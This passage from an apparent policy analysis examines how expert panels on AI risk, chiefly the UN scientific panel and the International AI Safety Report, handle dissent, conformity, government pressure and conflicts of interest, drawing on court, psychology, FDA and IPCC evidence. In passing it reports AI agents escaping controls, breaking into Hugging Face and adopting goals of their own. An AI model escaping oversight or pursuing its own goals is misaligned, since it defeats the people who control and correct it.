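The gap between all-Democratic and all-Republican panels was 27 points instead of 19. Replacing one Democratic appointee on an all-Democratic panel with a Republican one cut liberal rulings by 11 points, even though the two remaining Democratic appointees could still outvote the Republican. The party of a judge's two colleagues predicted her vote at least as well as her own party did.

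Richard Revesz had already found something similar in environmental cases on the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to federal agencies. The party of the other judges on a panel had a greater bearing on a judge's vote than the judge's own party. *Congressional Influence on Judicial Behavior* (Revesz, 2001), a larger study of the same court, again found ideological voting. It covered all challenges to the health and safety decisions of 20 agencies between 1970 and 1996.

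Two judges on a panel of three sometimes give way to the third. One explanation is that the third judge can act as a whistleblower, threatening to publish a dissent that shows the majority ignored an earlier ruling. Epstein and colleagues think that strength of feeling matters more. A judge who cares a great deal about a case will go to the trouble of dissenting, and a colleague who leans the other way but doesn't much mind may give in to avoid the unpleasantness, hoping for the same favour later. A determined minority can therefore gain by threatening to dissent when everybody dislikes dissents.

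Sunstein and colleagues found no panel effects in abortion and death penalty cases, where judges voted the same way whoever sat beside them. In criminal appeals and disputes over property the government had taken, even a judge's own party didn't predict the vote.

### Does collegiality improve judgment or hide disagreement?

Harry Edwards, a long-serving judge on the D.C. Circuit, objected to the picture of judges as politicians who sometimes keep quiet. In *The Effects of Collegiality on Judicial Decision Making* (2003), he argued that judges on a collegial court share an interest in getting the law right, which makes them willing to listen and change their minds. Collegiality in his sense doesn't require friendship or agreement. It allows professional norms, such as following precedent and answering the other side's best argument, to guide decisions, so that partisan preferences matter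 less. A Republican appointee who votes differently when she sits with two Democratic appointees may have heard an argument that two Republican colleagues would never have raised.

Judges often describe their work this way. *Circuit Personalities*, which draws on interviews with 18 appeals judges, argues that each court's customs create a bond among its judges and counterbalance partisan appointments. *Collegial Decision-Making in the US Courts of Appeals* (Edwards, 2020) combines a survey of these courts' chief judges with data on how rarely their colleagues publish separate opinions.

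Rare dissent could also mean that judges suppress their disagreement. Sunstein and colleagues say their data can't show whether an outnumbered judge was convinced, hid her doubts, or traded her vote for a more moderate opinion. Interviews don't resolve this either, since a judge who gave in to avoid conflict may prefer to remember that she was persuaded.

Vote changes at the Supreme Court offer a small clue that dissenters feel pressure to join the majority. The justices vote privately after hearing a case and can switch before the decision comes out. Epstein and colleagues cite figures for Justice Byron White, who moved to the majority in 22.5 per cent of the cases in which he had first voted with the minority, but moved to the minority in only 3.3 per cent of those in which he had first voted with the majority. Persuasion could explain some of this gap, because the larger side may more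 often have the better argument, but a sevenfold difference seems too large for that alone.

The panel effects are also some evidence against Edwards. A judge whose colleagues persuade her to read a discrimination law differently should keep her new reading when she sits with other judges the next month. If her votes keep changing with her colleagues, she is probably adapting to them, though she might also be hearing different arguments about the facts of each case, which wouldn't carry over to the next. The absence of panel effects in abortion cases doesn't settle the question, because a judge with strong convictions is both harder to persuade and more willing to accept the consequences of dissenting.

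Both things probably happen, but only one makes the panel's text reflect a member's doubt. In the running example, eight members find the evidence on AI agents too thin. Suppose one of them has worked with the drafter for years. The drafter knows that she worries about laboratory tests that don't resemble real use, and so limits the sentence to agents that have already escaped controls in practice. The sentence is now more accurate, and she signs it willingly. If she instead signs the original sentence to stay on good terms with the drafter, the text still records no dissent, but readers get neither her objection nor a more accurate sentence.

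### One ally, a consistent minority and a devil's advocate

Laboratory experiments can separate conformity from persuasion more cleanly, because the experimenter knows the right answer and controls what the rest of the group says. In *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), the psychologist Solomon Asch described asking students which of three lines matched a fourth. People answering alone were wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. Each student sat in a group whose other members were working for Asch and unanimously gave the wrong answer on most rounds. The 123 students went along with the group in 36.8 per cent of those rounds, although about a quarter of them never did.

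When Asch varied the size of the majority, students gave wrong answers 13.6 per cent of the time against two opponents and 31.8 per cent against three, but adding more opponents made little difference. When an ally gave the correct answer, students made only a quarter as many errors. Many students also said what they saw when the ally gave a wrong answer that differed from the majority's. If the ally later joined the majority, most of the pressure returned.

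The basic result has held up fairly well. Rod Bond and Peter Smith combined 133 studies of this kind in *Culture and Conformity* (1996) and found that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s. Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader repeated the experiment with students in Switzerland in *The Power of Social Influence* (2023). The students gave the wrong answer in 33 per cent of the critical rounds, or 25 per cent when correct answers earned money. They also conformed about 38 per cent of the time on political statements, which had no correct answer.

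Asch's students were among strangers and had no expertise to defend, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often a professor of computer science would yield. The effect of an ally probably carries over better, because it doesn't depend on the task being trivial. That effect matters in the UN panel's small drafting groups. If ten of 40 members doubt a sentence and six members drawn at random draft it, there is a 37 per cent chance that the group contains exactly one doubter. A doubter who is drawn has a 75 per cent chance of being joined by at least one of the other nine. If only two members of the panel hold a view and one of them is drawn, the chance that the other is also in the group is 13 per cent. An ally helps only after speaking up, which is hard if each is waiting for the other to go first.

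A minority can also influence the majority. Serge Moscovici, Elisabeth Lage and Martine Naffrechoux reversed Asch's design in *Influence of a Consistent Minority on the Responses of a Majority in a Color Perception Task* (1969). They showed blue slides to groups of six, two of whom worked for the experimenters. When these two called every slide green, the other four also said green in 8.4 per cent of their answers. When the two said green only two-thirds of the time, the others did so in 1.25 per cent of their answers, hardly more than when there was no such minority.

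The minority had a small but real influence, and repeating the same answer isn't always the best way to achieve it. In a 1974 version of the experiment by Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, a minority was more persuasive when its answers varied sensibly with the brightness of the slides than when it always said green. Wendy Wood and colleagues reviewed 97 studies in *Minority Influence* (1994) and found that minorities tended to affect people's private views of related questions more than what they said publicly about the disputed one. A dissenter on an AI panel might therefore lose the argument over a sentence and still change how her colleagues think about the next one, though nobody would see that influence in the text.

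Some organisations try to get the benefits of dissent without the friction by assigning one person to argue against the group. In *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared a person who really disagreed with three versions of an assigned devil's advocate. In one version the others knew the advocate believed her position, in another they knew she didn't, and in the third they didn't know what she believed. People came up with more and better solutions with the real dissenter than with any of the three advocates. People seem to take an argument less seriously when they know someone had to make it.

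Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already prefer. In *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (2002), a study of 201 employees and managers, Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey also found that including people who actually preferred another option reduced this bias more than appointing a devil's advocate did. This is a further argument for including real sceptics and real worriers on an AI panel, rather than asking a worried member to "play the sceptic" for an afternoon.

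### What AI experts stand to lose

The members of the UN panel serve for three years, far less time than many judges spend together. Evidence from courts suggests that this should make dissent easier, since judges are more reluctant to dissent from colleagues they have served with for longer. Hinkle and colleagues also found that appeals judges were less likely to dissent from someone they would probably sit with again soon. But the end of a term matters less for researchers than for judges, because AI experts will keep meeting at conferences, and one of them may review another's paper, sit on a committee that decides her grant application, or be asked for a reference. A professor with a permanent post has less to fear from dissenting than a younger researcher does.

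Co-authors have closer ties and more to lose from a public quarrel, but they also tend to agree in the first place, so a lack of dissent between them would be hard to interpret. Nobody seems to have published a count of joint papers among the members of these panels, although public bibliographies would make it easy. If members recorded private estimates before meeting, researchers could check whether co-authors whose estimates differed were less likely to voice their disagreement in meetings than other pairs whose estimates differed by the same amount.

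The UN panel held most of its meetings online. This probably makes objecting less awkward, because members don't have to spend time together afterwards and can privately message one another to ask whether they share a doubt. It may also make good compromises rarer. Nelson told the ABA Journal that judges need opportunities to get to know each other in person, and that it would be a mistake to keep doing everything by Zoom after the pandemic. The panel met in person only once, for three days, which is far less contact than judges have when they share a courthouse and see each other daily.

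A famous chair is harder to disagree with. The presiding judge on an appeals panel has one vote of three and no power over the other judges' careers. Bengio has no formal power over the UN panel members' careers either, but he is one of the best-known scientists in their field, and some of them may hope to work with him. Disagreeing with the acknowledged expert on a narrower subject can be just as hard. *Small-Group Dynamics, Ideology, and Decision Making on the US Courts of Appeals* (Miller and Curry, 2017) found that judges who sat with a specialist in an area of law were especially likely to vote in line with the specialist's ideology. The specialists also voted more ideologically than other judges, so colleagues who relied on their expertise may also have adopted their political leanings. On an AI panel, a member who defers to the only expert on cyberattacks could likewise adopt her general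 pessimism or optimism about AI.

Edwards's hopeful account depends on shared norms, and AI panels have fewer of these than courts do. A computer security researcher may regard one successful attack as proof that a system is vulnerable. An economist may want a comparison group before blaming AI for lost jobs, and a human rights lawyer may rely on a series of documented cases. Even if they agree completely about what happened when an AI agent escaped, the security researcher could accept a strong statement about whether developers can control agents, while the economist asks how often agents escape and under what conditions.

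Differences in professional standards make some objections easier to raise. "My field wouldn't accept this as evidence" sounds less like a personal attack than "you are exaggerating", and the member who says it can appeal to her profession's standards. But a member working outside her own field may keep quiet because she can't tell whether the evidence is weak or she has misunderstood how that field works. Caution can also become a norm, as some critics of climate assessments have argued, and then members who want a stronger warning find it harder to object than those who want a weaker one.

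Workload and procedure probably suppress dissent on these panels too. UN panel members fit their meetings around their usual jobs, and a member who rejects a paragraph may have to write a better one by the deadline. The UN panel has also announced no form for dissent, whereas dissent on an appeals court has a long, respected tradition, a standard form and a place in the published decision. The first UN panel member who wanted to dissent would have to ask for a form and explain why this disagreement deserved one when earlier ones had not. The differing-view notes in the Safety Report's original rules made dissent easier, while a silence procedure like the EU panel's makes it harder. Pressure from employers and governments can also discourage dissent on any of the panels.

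The large size of the UN panel has the opposite effect. If ten of its 40 members had doubts, and each independently had a one in ten chance of objecting, the chance of at least one objection would be 65 per cent. On a three-judge court with one doubter who was equally likely to object, it would be only 10 per cent. However, the most likely outcome on the UN panel would be a single objector, with a probability of 39 per cent. The other members might easily take her for an eccentric, even though a quarter of the panel had doubts.

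## Pressure from governments, employers and funders

Governments, companies and donors can also put pressure on an expert panel without attending its meetings. They can influence who is appointed, the content and timing of its text, and the funding for its work or its members' careers. Outsiders can check appointments fairly well because these leave a public record. Pressure could do the most damage through changes to the wording, which usually leave no such record.

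### Two American refusals

The United States backed the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report in January 2025 but not the second in February 2026. Bengio confirmed the refusal when the second edition came out, saying that the US government had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final one. The Department of Commerce, which had represented the United States on the advisory panel, did not respond when a journalist asked why. The United States had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization the month before, so the refusal may have had more to do with international bodies in general than with the report's contents.

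A government that backs the report nominates an adviser and lends its name, but it doesn't have to accept the findings or change any law. The American refusal was therefore mostly symbolic, though most of the leading AI companies are in the United States.

A government that can withhold its name until the last draft has some influence over the wording. The writers may have softened passages to keep the United States on board before they learned that it would leave anyway. Outsiders can't check, because the comments and the writers' replies don't appear to be public, whereas the IPCC publishes its reviewers' comments and the authors' replies once a report is finished. The US refusal didn't stop the Safety Report from appearing, or its writers from concluding that the evidence for several risks had grown substantially.

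The United States opposed the UN panel more openly. In February 2026, it requested a recorded General Assembly vote on the 40 proposed members. According to Digital Watch, 117 countries voted for the appointments, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 UN members did not vote. The United States called the panel an "overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Digital Watch gives no reason for Paraguay's vote.

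The United States objected to the panel's existence rather than to its members, two of whom are American. US officials took the same position that September. President Trump rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Arab News' *Why has the AI race reached the UN Security Council?* His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that rapid progress was no reason to restrict AI through new global governance structures, according to *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ* by the Polish broadcaster RMF24. Neither man disputed a specific finding of the panel.

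Ukraine supported the panel but saw a potential conflict of interest involving an expert whom Russia had nominated. Because there was only one list to vote on, Ukraine could do little except abstain.

### Why developing countries wanted a bigger role for governments

Governments had already argued about their own role when they negotiated the panel's founding resolution. Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries, describes the dispute in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations. The developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the panel on administration and governance, and a greater say in nominating experts. The developed countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence.

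Oweke's general account of such bodies suggests why they differed. Governments accept a scientific body as legitimate if they think it responds to their priorities and understands their circumstances, but its scientific credibility depends on its freedom to report what governments would rather not hear. A rich country with its own AI companies and research institutes can expect its concerns to reach the panel anyway, while a country with few specialists may have no route except its government. Developed countries could point to the IPCC's line-by-line approval to show how much influence a formal role can give governments.

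Governments differed in the same way in the February debate. Uruguay, speaking for the bloc of developing countries, called for their "fair inclusion" in shaping AI, and China wanted the panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue. The European Union and the United Kingdom stressed independence and scientific integrity, though Britain also wanted the panel to reflect diverse perspectives.

The developing countries got seats on the panel but no formal channel. By nationality, 19 of the 40 members, including the two from China, come from the bloc, which makes up more than two-thirds of the UN's membership. Nationality is also an imperfect guide to whose concerns a member knows best. Hoda Heidari is listed under Iran but is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Guterres said the panel would let all member states engage "on an equal footing" whatever their technological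 capacity (Euronews, 2026). All governments can read the panel's report, but those with few experts still have little say in which questions the panel asks.

### Deadlines and drafts

Governments have considerable control over the panel's deadlines. At its first meeting, in March, Guterres told the members to deliver an assessment in time for the Geneva Dialogue in July. A deadline like that can shape a report even if no one intends it to, because hurried members have to use whatever evidence is at hand.

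Much of that evidence comes from the companies. Tucker and colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden object that the panel's preliminary report warns about developers assessing their own systems but relies heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them. Research in medicine gives a reason to take this objection seriously. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (2017), by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, reviewed comparisons of drug and device studies and found that company-sponsored studies reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than other studies. Outsiders can repeat a benchmark test more cheaply than a clinical trial, so the bias may be smaller in AI. But the panel only reviews existing research, so it depends on others to repeat the test.

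There is less evidence that governments influenced the wording. The co-chairs briefed the General Assembly on 19 June, according to the UN transcript, 12 days before they published the report. Delegations could have complained then, but they had no power to approve or reject the findings. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the UN staff who helped draft and edit the report answered to the panel on content and to the United Nations University only on administrative matters.

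The panel has also used the timing of political events for its own purposes. It released an unedited version of its brief on the OpenAI incident on 21 September, while world leaders were gathering in New York.

### Who pays for the panel

The General Assembly asked Secretary-General António Guterres to support the panel "within existing resources". At a press conference in February, a reporter asked how the UN could do that when it expected to run out of money in July. Guterres replied that he had no doubt about finding the funds, according to the United Nations transcript. The panel's secretariat later thanked the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private philanthropy, for contributions that made the panel's work possible.

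Spain was also one of the two countries that led the negotiations on the founding resolution, and offered to host the panel's first in-person meeting. Nobody has produced evidence that Spain influenced any of the panel's findings, but influence would be easier to rule out if the terms of its support were public.

Tucker and colleagues complain that the report names the donors but gives no amounts or conditions, and does not separate money from help in kind. They say this is not evidence of capture, but they find it awkward that a panel which warns about the concentration of AI power relies on three rich governments and a fund with its roots in technology wealth. The missing amounts are the most important omission, because a donor who pays the drafting staff's salaries has more leverage than one who paid for a meeting room, and readers can't tell from a list of names which donor did which.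 Tucker and colleagues want donors to pay into a common pool, so that nobody can link one government's money to a particular publication. They also want a firewall between the panel's scientific work and its secretariat, which sits in a UN office with its own policy mandate.

In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in the British newspaper Byline Times that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The UN then acknowledged "conflicts" of interest, according to the article's headline, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*. The panel does not appear to have adopted a new disclosure policy since.

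A conflict of interest means that someone has a reason to favour one side, whether or not they do. A tie through a donor is less direct than a job. For it to affect a finding, the donor would have to care about the panel's wording, and the member would have to know or guess what the donor wanted. The donor's wishes aren't always obvious, because a donor may both invest in an AI company and pay for research on the dangers of AI.

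The panel's output gives some reassurance. Four days before Ahmed's article, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had announced that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked in the OpenAI incident, and that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. A panel that wanted to please OpenAI's backers would be unlikely to choose that subject. But the panel might be less frank about other companies, since someone with ties to a rival loses nothing when OpenAI looks careless. The finding about training methods is better evidence, because it applies to OpenAI's rivals too.

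### Members who work for technology companies

Four of the UN panel's 40 members work mainly for large US technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article. They include Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft, whose employers are named in *Maria Ressaová a Yoshua Bengio boli nominovaní do panelu OSN pre umelú*, a story by the Slovak news agency SITA. The count leaves out consulting work, shares, research grants and jobs at companies outside the United States. Oweke adds that some of the US companies have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their own employees.

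Guterres said that all members would serve independently of "any government, company, or institution", and each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. The more likely problem is pressure without instructions, which the promise doesn't cover. An employee can work out for herself which findings would hurt her company. Citizen Portal, a website that summarises official meetings, reports that a UN official said members would be unpaid. If so, they depend on their usual employers for their income and probably for the time to attend.

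At an event in New York on 21 September, Barral, a Google executive, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful" when a reporter asked about former AI company employees who had warned of human extinction. Her remark reveals little about her employer's influence, because Ressa and Bengio, neither of whom works for a large technology company, also criticised alarmist language at the event, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. People who object to such language can still disagree about how dangerous AI is. Two days later, Bengio told the Security Council that the dangers of AI were "real and close", according to RMF24's report in Polish.

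Members outside these companies have interests too. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists Bengio as co-president of LawZero, a non-profit organisation that works on safer AI. Donors have more reason to support such work if they believe AI is dangerous. Nobody has shown that this affects his judgment either, but a rule that covered only reasons to play down risk would not apply to interests like his.

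Critics have found different biases in the preliminary report. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that the report's language hides the people behind the technology, although he praises one passage that blames harm mainly on design and deployment decisions. Tucker and colleagues think the report gives too much space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, and too little to the harms and inequalities that existing systems cause. They point out that these priorities match the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members. A company might welcome the first bias, but company influence less easily explains the second.

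### Do financial ties predict votes?

The FDA's advisory committees allow a better test, because their members disclose financial interests and then vote on the record. Peter Lurie and colleagues examined 221 meetings from 2001 to 2004 in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at Food and Drug Administration Drug Advisory Committee Meetings* (2006). At 73 per cent of the meetings, at least one member or voting consultant disclosed a conflict. Across all the meetings, 28 per cent of members and voting consultants disclosed one, but only 1 per cent stepped aside. Excluding everyone with a conflict would have made most votes on specific drugs somewhat less favourable but wouldn't have changed the outcome at any meeting.

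In *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014), Genevieve Pham-Kanter studied the votes of almost 1,400 committee members between 1997 and 2011, and distinguished between kinds of financial tie. In the table, the sponsor is the company whose product the committee was reviewing. The last column converts her odds ratios into the chance of a favourable vote from a member who would otherwise be equally likely to vote either way.

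| Member's financial interests | Odds of voting for the sponsor, relative to members without ties | Chance of a vote for the sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 | 54% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 60% |
| Seat on an advisory board for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 83% |

The result for members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors could easily be due to chance. A tie to the sponsor alone made more difference, and a seat on its advisory board made a great deal of difference. Companies probably invite doctors who already like their products, so some of these members might have voted the same way without the tie. That may not matter much for a panel, because members who favour a company tilt the vote whether or not the tie caused their view.

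If the four company employees on the UN panel were as biased as the FDA members on sponsors' advisory boards, each would have a 17 per cent chance of supporting a finding that hurts the industry, instead of 50 per cent. If all the other members had a 50 per cent chance, the expected number of supporters would fall from 20 to 18.7. That could change the result of a close majority vote, but of few others.

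The UN panel works by consensus, however, so a single determined objector can get a sentence softened for all 40 members. If six members drawn at random drafted the sentence, there would be a 49 per cent chance that they included at least one of the four. A full-time job is also a stronger tie than a seat on an advisory board. But an FDA committee judges one company's product, whereas most of the UN panel's findings concern the whole field, so an employee has less to gain from slanting any particular sentence.

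### What members have to disclose

Nobody can run a similar test on the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, because its members' declarations of interest aren't public. According to its FAQ, the panel requires members to disclose all financial, professional and personal interests that could create a conflict. The table compares this with the rules of three older bodies, as Tucker and colleagues describe them, and with Article 68 of the EU's AI Act.

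| Body | What happens to members' declarations |
|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | Anyone can look up an individual member's form in a searchable database |
| WHO | Members' interests are open before meetings and reports |
| IPCC | A standing committee reviews the forms in confidence |
| EU scientific panel under the AI Act | Each member's declaration must be publicly available |
| UN panel on AI | Members must disclose their interests, but no individual declarations appear in the report |

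Deborah Cohen and Philip Carter reported in *WHO and the Pandemic Flu "Conspiracies"* (2010) that scientists who had helped to write the WHO's guidance on pandemic flu had also done paid work for drug companies that stood to gain from it. The WHO hadn't made this public. A review committee later found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the WHO's decisions during the 2009 flu pandemic, but it criticised the lack of timely disclosure. Suspicion had already spread by then, and the UN panel could face the same problem if journalists keep discovering ties that it could have announced itself.

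Disclosing conflicts of interest doesn't remove bias, though, and can make it worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore paid advisers more if the people they advised overestimated the value of coins in a jar. When the advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and their listeners didn't discount the advice enough. The advisers may have felt that the warning entitled them to exaggerate. A scientist with a reputation to protect might behave better than a stranger in an experiment, but the result supports Tucker and colleagues' argument that disclosure alone isn't enough. They want a standing committee to review conflicts, with rules on when a member must step aside.

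Stepping aside is easy when a question concerns one company. A Microsoft employee could leave the room while the panel discusses OpenAI, in which Microsoft is a major investor. It's much harder when the question is whether developers can control AI agents at all, because the answer affects every AI company. An employee who stepped aside from all such questions could contribute little to a panel about AI.

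### What a panel loses without insiders

A panel that excluded everyone with ties to industry would avoid the problem but lose expertise. The people who train and test frontier models know things that never appear in papers, such as which safeguards engineers switch off during an evaluation. A strict ban would also exclude many academics, because companies fund so much AI research. The EU panel excludes AI providers' employees, but it can ask the Commission to get information from a company. The UN panel can't, so its insiders' knowledge is harder to replace.

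Panel members who work for AI companies may not be able to share much of what they know, because employees usually owe their company confidentiality. An insider may tell colleagues that a claim about her company's models is wrong without being free to explain why, so they have to decide whether to trust her. She is most useful when she can point them to public evidence they missed or explain how the relevant tests normally work.

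Panels can use such knowledge without giving companies a say in the conclusions. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that nobody on the core expert committee should have direct ties to industry or government. Companies would have their own advisory council, and each working group of 15 to 20 people could include up to three experts with industry ties. The FDA gives industry representatives a seat on its drug committees but no vote. A panel that negotiates its text without voting could do something equivalent by letting company employees explain the evidence and correct errors, then leaving the final wording to the other members.

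Panels could also appoint former employees, who know how the companies work and no longer draw a salary from them. But many still own shares, and some left after a quarrel. Their knowledge also goes out of date quickly. For example, someone who left a frontier company in early 2025 has never worked with the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

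## How dissent is recorded and what is lost when it is not

A panel member who is willing to object to the text still needs a place to record the objection. Some panels offer a single sentence at the front of the report, and others let the minority write a separate report. The form determines whether a minister learns that somebody objected, how many people did, or why.

### From a disclaimer to a minority report

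In the running example, 30 panel members accept a sentence about controlling AI agents, eight find the evidence too thin and two reject it. The table shows six ways to record that split, from least to most visible.

| Form | What the panel might print | What readers learn |
|---|---|---|
| General disclaimer | "No member is expected to endorse every point" | Somebody may disagree with something |
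| "Experts disagree" in the text | "Some experts consider the evidence too thin" | A second view exists |
| Probability range | "Members put the chance of reliable control at 5 to 90 per cent" | How far apart the members are |
| Differing-view note | A signed paragraph by one of the two who reject the sentence | One objector's name and reasons |
| Published vote | 30 accept, eight are unconvinced, two reject | The size of each camp |
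| Minority report | Several pages by the two who reject it | Their whole case |

A more visible record of dissent isn't always more informative. A vote shows how many panelists took each side but not their reasons. A dissenting note explains one panelist's reasons, but readers can't tell how many colleagues quietly agree.

The UN panel's report and all three editions of the Safety Report carry a general disclaimer. According to the 2024 and 2025 disclaimers, the Safety Report "does not represent" the views of the Chair or of any individual writer or adviser. Taken literally, this means that none of them held the views in the report, including the Chair, who was responsible for it. Bengio and colleagues changed the wording to "does not necessarily represent" in 2026, which is more accurate but gives readers little information, because it would be true whether one adviser objected to a single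 word or fifteen thought the report was wrong about its main risk.

The Safety Report mostly uses the second form. The interim edition of May 2024 reported that some experts thought a slowdown in AI progress was by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or even likely. It also explained that people often disagree about large risks because they have different expectations of how society will respond. That explanation is useful to a government, which can influence the response. But these passages describe the views of researchers in general. The first two editions also stated that their contributors "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", but did not list the questions.

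A probability range does not show how panel members' views are distributed within it. A range of 1 to 40 per cent might come from two camps at opposite ends or from 40 people who are all equally unsure. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to use calibrated language, in which set terms show how strong the evidence is. In IPCC reports, for example, "likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent. This would make the UN panel's findings clearer, but they still would not show that a member would have preferred "very likely".

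None of the three AI panels has published a vote or a minority report. The EU's panel has so far announced questions for companies rather than findings, so its members have had little to dissent from. Minority reports have a longer history elsewhere. When a British royal commission reported on poverty in 1909, four of its members, including the social reformer Beatrice Webb, published their own plan for replacing the Poor Law. The government adopted neither the majority's report nor the minority's, but the minority's ideas influenced the welfare state that Britain built in the 1940s.

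### Two notes from Ireland

Of the three panels, only the Safety Report's has published rules that let members have their disagreements printed. The UK Government procedure allows them to appear in footnotes or an appendix.

The interim edition of the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) includes a page headed "Differing views". It contains two notes, both from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee to the 32-member advisory panel.

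In the first, Seoighe objected that the tone was "excessively negative". The report pointed out that people can still shape the future of AI, but he thought its language could suggest that the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and that policymakers might take less notice of the report as a result.

In the second note, he asked for future editions to assess how generative AI affects society, including the information people receive, education and democratic processes, and to cover regulation as well as technical solutions. He also asked for an explanation of how assessing a system's effects on human rights before anyone builds or uses it could reduce risks, and called its absence significant.

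Neither note disputes a particular finding. No panel member used the procedure to argue that the report overstated or understated the likelihood of loss of control, although the contributors admitted to major disagreements about risks. The text may have described both sides well enough that nobody felt the need to object. Or the nominees, many of whom worked for governments, may have been reluctant to put their names to a public objection.

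The notes may also reflect the views of more people than the one who signed them. In an interview for Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025), Seoighe said he had acted as a conduit for Ireland's AI experts and named three of them. He said Ireland had objected to the treatment of human rights in earlier drafts and the British team had dealt with this in later versions. So the subject of the second note got a response. It is harder to tell whether the first did, because people may never agree on whether a text is too gloomy.

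The January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, published by the UK government, has no section for differing views. Its conclusion is followed by a list of acronyms, a glossary and references. The February 2026 edition, by Bengio and colleagues, has no such section either. Under the original rules, that leaves footnotes as the only other place for a note of dissent. A UK government page updated in July 2025 still said that dissenting views could appear in the report, so the option seems to have remained after the first full edition.

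Perhaps the writers settled objections while drafting, as Seoighe's account suggests, or members decided that a note wasn't worth the trouble. The UK government reported that the Chair and writers of the 2025 edition had considered all feedback and included it "where needed". Without notes, outsiders can't see which comments the Chair and writers thought unnecessary. The 2026 edition had a narrower scope and left human rights to other assessments. Ireland still had a nominee on the panel, but readers can't tell whether that person objected to the change.

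### The UN panel's disclaimer and its critics

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI relies on a disclaimer to cover disagreement among its members. Tucker and colleagues objected a week after the panel published its report. They argued that 40 experts from different disciplines and regions can be expected to disagree, and that a scientific panel is valuable because it can make that disagreement visible.

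In its disclaimer, the panel wrote that no member "is expected to endorse" every point. Critics paraphrase this as "no member endorses every point", but the panel's wording allows for the possibility that all 40 members endorsed everything. This makes the disclaimer even less informative than its critics suggest.

The dispute depends partly on what the panel's mandate means. The panel could argue that the "disagreements" it must document are those among the world's scientists, which it can describe without revealing its own. Tucker and colleagues think it should also show disagreements among its members. Their reading seems better in practice, because with members from so many fields and countries, a split among them is evidence of how scientists disagree, and readers have no other way to learn about that split.

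The panel does not appear to have answered the criticism. Ressa's remarks at the report's launch, a week before the objection, come closest to an answer. She said that scientists from every region had looked at the same evidence and "arrived at the same place", according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General*. If they did, the panel had little dissent to print. But she also described some findings as contested, and the panel could have listed them on one page.

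Lack of time is a fair excuse for a preliminary report that, according to Ressa, the members wrote in about a month and a half. It will be a weaker excuse for the next annual report. The panel has promised that its later work will examine "tensions" as well as trends.

The preliminary report includes a section on gaps in the evidence, but a gap is different from a disagreement. If nobody knows how often AI agents escape their controls, a government should pay for more research. If half the panel thinks it knows and the other half disagrees, the government also needs to hear both arguments.

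Published drafts could reveal some disagreement even if no one writes a dissent. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* suggested that working groups release their reports as preliminary drafts before consulting the main expert committee. Outsiders could then compare the drafts with the final reports and see which sentences became weaker, though not who asked for the changes.

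### How ice dropped out of a forecast

Climate science shows what a panel can lose when its members can't agree. In 2001, the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 9 to 88 centimetres by the end of the century. In its next report, in 2007, the range was 18 to 59 centimetres. A reader comparing the two might have thought that the worst case was now a third lower.

But the new range left out part of the danger. Some glaciers in Greenland and West Antarctica had sped up in ways that computer models couldn't reproduce, and scientists didn't know how much more ice might slide into the sea. The 2007 range therefore excluded future increases in the speed of ice flow. The IPCC explained this in its summary. It added that the upper end would rise by another 10 to 20 centimetres if the extra ice loss grew in proportion to warming, and that it could not rule out more. The numbers in the table still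 stopped at 59. (The two reports also used slightly different dates and treated uncertainty differently, so ice explains only part of the change.)

Michael Oppenheimer, who had helped to write IPCC reports, criticised this outcome with three colleagues in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007). They argued that panels seeking consensus often set aside uncertainty about how a system works, because members struggle to agree on a number for it. Governments already accepted that the climate was warming, so a full account of the uncertainties would be more useful to them than further agreement. Oppenheimer and his colleagues wanted the IPCC to describe the range of views among its authors, including where they had disagreed.

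Jessica O'Reilly, Naomi Oreskes and Oppenheimer later interviewed scientists involved in the assessments for *The Rapid Disintegration of Projections* (2012). They concluded that new observations had undermined the earlier consensus on West Antarctica, and that the way the IPCC chose its authors and divided the work among them had also made it harder to agree on a new projection. The estimate could disappear without anyone suppressing a dissenting view, because the IPCC authors left the number out when they couldn't agree on one. A planner who used the table was in effect counting it as zero.

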